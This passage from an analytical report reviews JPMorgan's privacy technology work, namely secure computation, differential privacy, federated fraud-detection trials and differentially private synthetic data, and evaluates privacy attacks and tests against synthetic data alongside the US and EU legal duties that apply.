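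The results suggest that the production system uses the private range. With an epsilon of 0.3, noise based on trading volume would average more than three times a stock's daily volume in each draw. The published quantities would then often be very inaccurate, but in the simulations only about 3.5% were far enough off to cause a loss if funds accepted them in full. If the production code does follow the formula, the theorem's proof doesn't cover it.

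### Claims to be first

In their published abstract, Polychroniadou and colleagues call Prime Match the first secure multi-party computation system running live "in the financial world". In the full version and the slides, they narrow this to the "traditional" financial world, which presumably excludes cryptocurrency firms. They also credit a 2008 sugar beet auction in the slides as the first one-time use of the technique. The Atlas-X researchers claim the first use of differential privacy in the financial sector, "to our knowledge".

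Both claims are plausible but hard to check, because banks rarely describe their internal systems. The evidence that the systems are in production also comes from the bank's own staff.

### Project AIKYA

Project AIKYA is closer to the lab's original fraud problem, since it tests whether banks can train a shared model without pooling their transactions. Kinexys ran it with J.P. Morgan's Machine Learning Center of Excellence, which is also separate from AI Research.

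*Project AIKYA*, by Upadhyay, Tickoo and colleagues, describes a first test with the US bank BNY. Bank 1's training data included payments made far from the customer's expected location, and Bank 2's included large payments from very new accounts. Each bank trained a small neural network with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons. Each network detected the type of anomaly in its own bank's data well and the other type badly.

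A server then averaged the two models using Flower, the framework that now also offers OPA. After the first round, both banks' models got worse, because averaging changed weights that had worked on each bank's own data without adding enough information about the other bank's anomaly. The banks retrained and averaged again, and by the fourth round the shared model detected both types of anomaly.

All the data were synthetic, and 25% to 35% of the transactions were anomalous, far more than in real payments. The test used no privacy technology beyond federated learning, so the server received each bank's exact weights.

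*Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test by J.P. Morgan, BNY, Royal Bank of Canada (RBC), the security company DeepTempo and the chipmaker NVIDIA. They simulated five banks with 200,000 synthetic transactions each, of which 0.5% to 0.6% were fraudulent. The transactions included four types of fraud, and no bank's training data contained all four. The model was again a small neural network, with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 neurons.

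The researchers scored the models by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of frauds caught. A perfect model scores 1.

| Training | Rounds | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank alone | 20 | 0.643 |
| Federated | 20 | 0.903 |
| All data in one place | 20 | 0.925 |
| Federated, longer run | 100 | 0.920 |
| Same, epsilon 50 | 100 | 0.889 |
| Same, epsilon 10 | 100 | 0.879 |
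| Same, epsilon 1 | 100 | 0.791 |

Federated learning performed almost as well as pooling the data, and even at an epsilon of 1 it did much better than the banks did alone. But the design of the test partly explains the large gap, since a bank can hardly learn to detect a type of fraud missing from its data. The frauds also followed simple rules. In one type, the researchers moved the cell tower used for a payment far from the customer's address, and the model received the distance between the two as an input. Real criminals change their methods once banks learn to detect them. Roth and colleagues acknowledge this and call for trials on real transactions before any bank uses such a model.

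The privacy guarantee was also weak, since an epsilon of 10 allows a single transaction to change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 22,000. The server could still see each bank's individual update, because Roth and colleagues assumed that all participants were honest and left secure aggregation, which OPA provides, for later work.

In its announcement of the results, J.P. Morgan wrote that each institution trained a model "on its own data" and that raw data stayed within each institution's environment. It mentioned that the tests ran on NVIDIA's cloud but did not mention that the data were synthetic, so a reader could easily conclude that the banks had tested the system on real customers' payments.

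Swift, which carries payment messages between banks, also ran a federated fraud-detection pilot. Its participants included ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo, and Google Cloud was a technology partner.

### FedSyn

An earlier paper from the bank's blockchain unit, *FedSyn* (Behera, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022), proposed that institutions jointly train a generator of synthetic data. It uses a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces artificial records and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Each institution trains both networks on its own data and adds noise to the weights for differential privacy. Federated learning then combines the noisy weights into a shared generator, and a permissioned blockchain, a shared ledger open only to approved members, connects the participants. An institution could then produce records that reflect patterns in the others'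 data without seeing their real records.

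## Synthetic data, privacy attacks and the rules the bank must follow

The AI lab has its own work on synthetic data, separate from FedSyn. In *Six Levels of Privacy*, Balch, Potluru and colleagues (2024) give three uses for such data. A bank can share artificial records more freely than real ones, between its own business lines and with outsiders. It can add them to real training data to fill gaps. It can also use them to test its systems, for example by planting known fraud patterns and checking whether a detector flags those patterns.

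The lab also offers data to outside researchers on request. JPMorganChase's *Synthetic Data* page shows samples of money-laundering records, customer journeys, payments, stock orders, option prices and document images. The lab generated the first three with a simulator that plans and carries out the actions of imaginary customers. The option prices come from a neural network trained on historical market prices. According to eFinancialCareers, the bank says universities including Cornell and Stanford use its data sets to develop algorithms.

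The page also describes a seven-step process for making such data. The lab computes statistics for the real data, builds a generator, runs it and compares the statistics of the two data sets, with optional steps for calibrating and refining the generator. The comparison checks whether the synthetic data are realistic, but none of the steps involves attacking the data to find out what they reveal.

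### What synthetic data can reveal

Synthetic records can expose real people if the generator learned from their data. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey written mostly by Google researchers, calls the belief that synthetic data are inherently private "a common and dangerous misconception". Balch and colleagues describe three kinds of attack, illustrated here with banking examples.

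- **Membership inference** finds out whether a person's record was in the training data. If a bank trained a generator on customers who had defaulted on a loan, membership alone would reveal the default.
- **Attribute inference** fills in something the attacker doesn't know about a person. Someone who knows a neighbor's age, postcode and employer could look for matching records and infer the neighbor's credit card balance.
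- **Property inference** reveals facts about the data set as a whole. A competitor could use a synthetic customer file to estimate how much of the bank's lending goes to one industry.

Property inference is hard to prevent because realistic synthetic data must preserve many of the real data's averages and proportions. Balch and colleagues note that blocking it necessarily makes the synthetic data less faithful.

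### Synthetic data from KD-trees

The lab has designed a generator with a differential privacy guarantee. In *Differentially Private Synthetic Data Using KD-Trees*, Kreačić, Nouri and colleagues (2023) start from a simple method that treats each record as a point in space, with one dimension per numerical column. They cut the space into equal cubes, count the records in each and add Laplace noise to every count. Replacing one record can lower one count by 1 and raise another by 1, so the sensitivity is 2 and the noise has scale $2/\epsilon$. They then drop cubes whose noisy count is below a threshold and publish the centers of the rest, weighted by their noisy counts.

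Empty cubes need noise too, because otherwise every published cube would be known to contain at least one real record. With ten slices per column, two columns give 100 cubes, but 29 columns give $10^{29}$, almost all of them empty. At a threshold of zero, about half of the empty cubes would produce output records that don't resemble any real ones.

The improved method makes small boxes where there are many records and leaves large ones elsewhere. It uses a KD-tree, a structure that halves a box along one column after another.

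1. Draw a box around all the data and cut it in half along the first column.
2. Cut each half along the next column, and so on. The first few levels of cuts ignore the data, so they cost no privacy.
3. After that, count the records in each box, add noise, and cut the box again only if the result is above a threshold.
4. Stop when the boxes reach a minimum size, however many records they contain.
5. Add fresh noise to the count of each final box, drop the low counts, and publish the centers of the remaining boxes with their noisy counts.

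Noise therefore enters twice, in the decisions to cut and in the final counts. If the decisions use an epsilon of $\epsilon_1$ and the counts use $\epsilon_2$, the published data have an epsilon of $\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2$. Replacing one record can change the counts along two paths through the tree. With $L$ levels of noisy decisions, each decision therefore needs Laplace noise of scale

$$\lambda=\frac{2L}{\epsilon_1}.$$

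The proof has a gap that matters in practice. The algorithm sets the edges of the first box at the smallest and largest values in the private data, so removing a customer with a far larger balance than anyone else moves the edges and every cut that depends on them. Kreačić and colleagues assume in a footnote that data sets differing in one record fit the same box. They call the assumption mild, but it isn't mild for bank balances. A bank could fix the problem by choosing the edges in advance without looking at the data. Ponomareva and colleagues make the general point that dividing data into bins also needs differential privacy.

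On artificial data with two and five columns, the lab's methods reproduced the distribution more accurately than earlier algorithms by Balog and colleagues. They did less well on real data. Kreačić and colleagues compared their method with DP-MERF, a neural generator, on the Kaggle card-fraud data from Byrd and Polychroniadou's experiment. They trained 12 types of classifier on the synthetic records and tested them on real ones. The scores below are average areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect classifier.

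| Epsilon | KD-tree | DP-MERF |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.627 | 0.880 |
| 1 | 0.572 | 0.792 |
| 0.1 | 0.503 | 0.564 |

Kreačić and colleagues concede that DP-MERF scores higher than their KD-tree method. DP-MERF also keeps more of its margin above 0.5, the score for random guessing, as privacy increases. When epsilon falls from 10 to 1, DP-MERF keeps 77% of that margin and the KD-tree method keeps 57%. At 0.1, they keep 17% and 2%. Kreačić and colleagues say that their method degrades more slowly, which is true of the raw scores, but the margin is a better measure because it excludes what guessing would score.

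The settings probably explain part of the weak result. The tree had at most 60 levels for about 30 columns, so it could cut each column only about twice. If transaction amounts ran from 0 to 20,000 dollars, everything up to 5,000 dollars would fall into one range. Decisions at half of the levels were also noisy. If half of a total epsilon of 1 went to those decisions, the noise would have a scale of 120 records, and the data set had only 492 frauds.

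A person can inspect the method's boxes and see where each synthetic record came from, which is hard with a neural network. But the method suits only numerical columns. Kreačić and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of categorical columns, and bank data have many of these, such as country, merchant type and card type.

### The state of the field in 2026

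For tables, Ponomareva and colleagues find that the best methods still use marginals, which are counts for a few columns at a time, such as the number of customers for each combination of country and card type. AIM, a leading example published in 2022, repeatedly looks for a marginal that its current model reproduces badly, measures it with noise and refits the model, until it has used up its epsilon. It then draws synthetic records from the model.

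Neural generators haven't overtaken this approach on ordinary tables, though a transformer, the type of network behind language models, beat AIM on two data sets with complicated relationships among many columns. Ponomareva and colleagues also describe a 2025 benchmark that AIM won, but the benchmark left out generators based on language models.

Kreačić and colleagues didn't compare their KD-tree method with AIM. The method did much worse than DP-MERF, so it is unlikely to be the best available today, at least for data like card transactions.

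Ponomareva and colleagues call a privacy guarantee strong if epsilon is at most 1 and reasonable if it is at most 10. They say that above 10 the guarantee means little on its own. These tiers are meant for guarantees that protect everything a person contributed, but the guarantee in the KD-tree fraud test protects only one transaction.

### Six levels of privacy

Balch and colleagues rank ways of making synthetic data by how well they protect the original data. The table summarizes their ranking, but its entry for the remaining risk at level 4 is an inference from the method.

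| Level | Method | Defense | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mask names and other identifiers | Hides who each record belongs to | Attackers can match the other columns with public records |
| 2 | Also add noise or swap values between records | Makes matches unreliable | Some matches may survive, and the data become less useful |
| 3 | Train a generator and draw new records | Breaks the link between real and published rows | The generator may reproduce what it learned from |
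| 4 | Test the level 3 data with known attacks | Catches data that fail | The tests may miss a leak |
| 5 | Simulate the process, tuned to real statistics | No model learns from real records | Attackers may recover the statistics |
| 6 | Simulate without tuning | Nothing comes from real data | The data may be unrealistic |

Balch and colleagues put the lab's own KD-tree method at level 3 and its stock market simulations at level 5.

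The order of the levels is a reasonable rough guide to techniques, but it can mislead if read as a ranking of protection. Differential privacy can be applied at level 2, by adding noise to the records, or at level 3, inside the generator. With a small epsilon, it limits what any attacker can learn about one record, even with methods not yet invented. A level 4 data set may have no such limit and may only have withstood the attacks that someone tried.

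Level 3 also groups generators that have a privacy guarantee with generators that have none. Balch and colleagues warn that a million records drawn from a model of 1,000 originals would cluster around those originals. This is a real danger with an ordinary generator, but drawing more records from a differentially private one causes no further privacy loss, because the generator doesn't go back to the real data.

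Level 5 can also be weaker than it looks. If a bank tunes a simulation to the average balance at a branch with three large customers, that average may reveal a lot about each of them, as in the salary example. A level number is therefore much less informative than the epsilon, the unit it protects and the list of attacks the data withstood.

### How far to trust attack tests

Balch and colleagues say that each business must choose the level 4 attacks and passing scores for its own use, since some leaks may be acceptable in one case and not in another. This is sensible, but it means two business lines could both claim level 4 after very different tests.

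A popular privacy test for synthetic data measures the distance from each synthetic record to the closest real training record. The data pass if they are no closer to the training data than other real records are. The test takes little computation, but it is unreliable. In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) ran it on more than 10,000 synthetic data sets from three older types of generator, using two censuses and a Portuguese bank's marketing records. Most of the data sets passed, but membership attacks still worked on many unusual records, and worked as well on data sets that passed as on those that failed.

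A US census data set, for example, contains only one person whose native country is the Netherlands. The generator produced that value in 92% of cases when the training data included this person and never when it didn't, so anyone who saw the value could be confident that the person was in the training data. The distance test missed this because one column among 15 hardly changes the overall distance. A bank would have the same problem with its only customer in a particular country or profession.

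The risk extended beyond such outliers. In one setup, Yao and colleagues attacked all 1,000 training records and did noticeably better than guessing on 200 of them.

Membership attacks, which try to identify the records a model was trained on, are a better test. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 71 participants attacked synthetic versions of a Czech bank's transactions. The synthetic data came from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic records. Each model was trained on 20,000 transactions. Participants had to identify training records while wrongly flagging at most 10% of other records, so random guessing would find 10% of the training records. The winning team found the following shares.

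| What the attacker had | Transactions only | Transactions linked to other tables |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data and the generator | 46% | 35% |
| Synthetic data only | 25% | 23% |

Half of the candidates were training records, so an attacker who had only the synthetic transactions would have been right about 71% of the time when flagging a record, compared with 50% for guessing. The contest gave the attackers 30 practice models of each type with known training data, which a real attacker might not have.

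The winning team's paper, *Winning the MIDST Challenge* (2025), reports that existing attacks on diffusion models, designed for images, worked poorly on tables. The team succeeded only after developing a new attack. A bank that had tested its synthetic data with the older attacks could have judged the data safe shortly before the new attack appeared.

*CoRTeC* (2026), which presents a differentially private method for tables, states this limit of its own tests: "These attacks bound leakage only as far as they are strong." The tests include a check that substitutes real training records for synthetic ones to see whether the attacks can detect an obvious leak.

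Attack tests are still worth running on data with a mathematical privacy guarantee. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that a small programming error can invalidate the guarantee without anyone noticing, and an attack on the finished data may expose the error. When epsilon is large, tests also give some idea of the practical risk. The best protection is therefore a generator with a small epsilon that has also passed strong attacks. It would count as level 4, the same as an ordinary generator that had passed weak attacks.

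### From attacks to legal duties

Balch and colleagues connect the attacks to four kinds of legal and business risk in the United States.

- **The Fair Credit Reporting Act** restricts data from credit bureaus to the purposes that the act lists. By their account, this applies even after a firm removes identifying details, and the firm must also make sure that nobody can infer a person's identity from the remaining columns.
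- **The rules on unfair, deceptive or abusive acts or practices** apply if a firm uses or shares data against customers' choices or its own promises to them.
- **Litigation** may follow if released data expose people or statistics. Data from outside vendors are a particular risk because contracts define how the bank may use them.
- **Competitive risk** arises if the data reveal the bank's client base or the companies it is interested in. This could also raise antitrust and insider-trading concerns.

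The researchers link membership and attribute inference to the first three risks, and property inference to litigation and competitive risk. They also link "model inference" to all four, without defining it. These links are their own judgment, and they cite no court cases or regulators' decisions to support them.

Differential privacy addresses only part of this list. It limits membership and attribute inference, but it is designed to preserve facts about the group, so it does little to hide the bank's client mix from a competitor. And if a contract or the Fair Credit Reporting Act forbids using the data for a new purpose, training a generator on it for that purpose may already be a violation, however private the output is.

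The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act also requires US financial institutions to tell customers how they share personal financial information, let them opt out of some sharing with outside companies, and keep the information secure. The act's privacy rules don't cover information that doesn't identify a consumer, so a bank that shares synthetic data has a strong reason to show that the data don't identify anyone.

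The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation exempts anonymous data, meaning data from which nobody can identify a person by means reasonably likely to be used. Yao and colleagues argue that firms should support claims of anonymity with membership attacks instead of distance tests. Leaving records where they are doesn't exempt federated learning from the regulation, because each client still processes personal data when it trains, and its updates can leak some of that data.

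### What the bank does with these methods

In its public statements, the bank says more about access controls than about privacy technology. The JPMorganChase Institute's data privacy protocols prohibit research data that identifies specific people or entities. Researchers undergo background checks, sign confidentiality agreements and may use the data only for approved research. The Institute publishes economic research and is separate from the AI lab, so its protocols don't show how the lab or the bank's business lines handle data.

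Balch and colleagues write that their six levels "can provide guidance to businesses". In their example, a business might allow internal sharing of level 2 data from a less critical source but require level 4 for more sensitive data. They don't name a business line that has adopted this proposal, whereas the Atlas-X researchers reported the epsilon that the trading desk chose.

Press coverage leaves it unclear whether JPMorgan uses synthetic data. An undated eFinancialCareers article said that the bank did not appear to have begun implementing it. WatersTechnology's *Wall Street hesitates on synthetic data as AI push gathers steam* reported that JP Morgan and Deutsche Bank disagreed about using synthetic data to train language models, and that Deutsche Bank's enthusiasm was fading three years after it invested in a synthetic data company. Ponomareva and colleagues write that differentially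 private synthetic data are not yet widely used, and that experts who work with data worry that the added noise will lead them to wrong conclusions.
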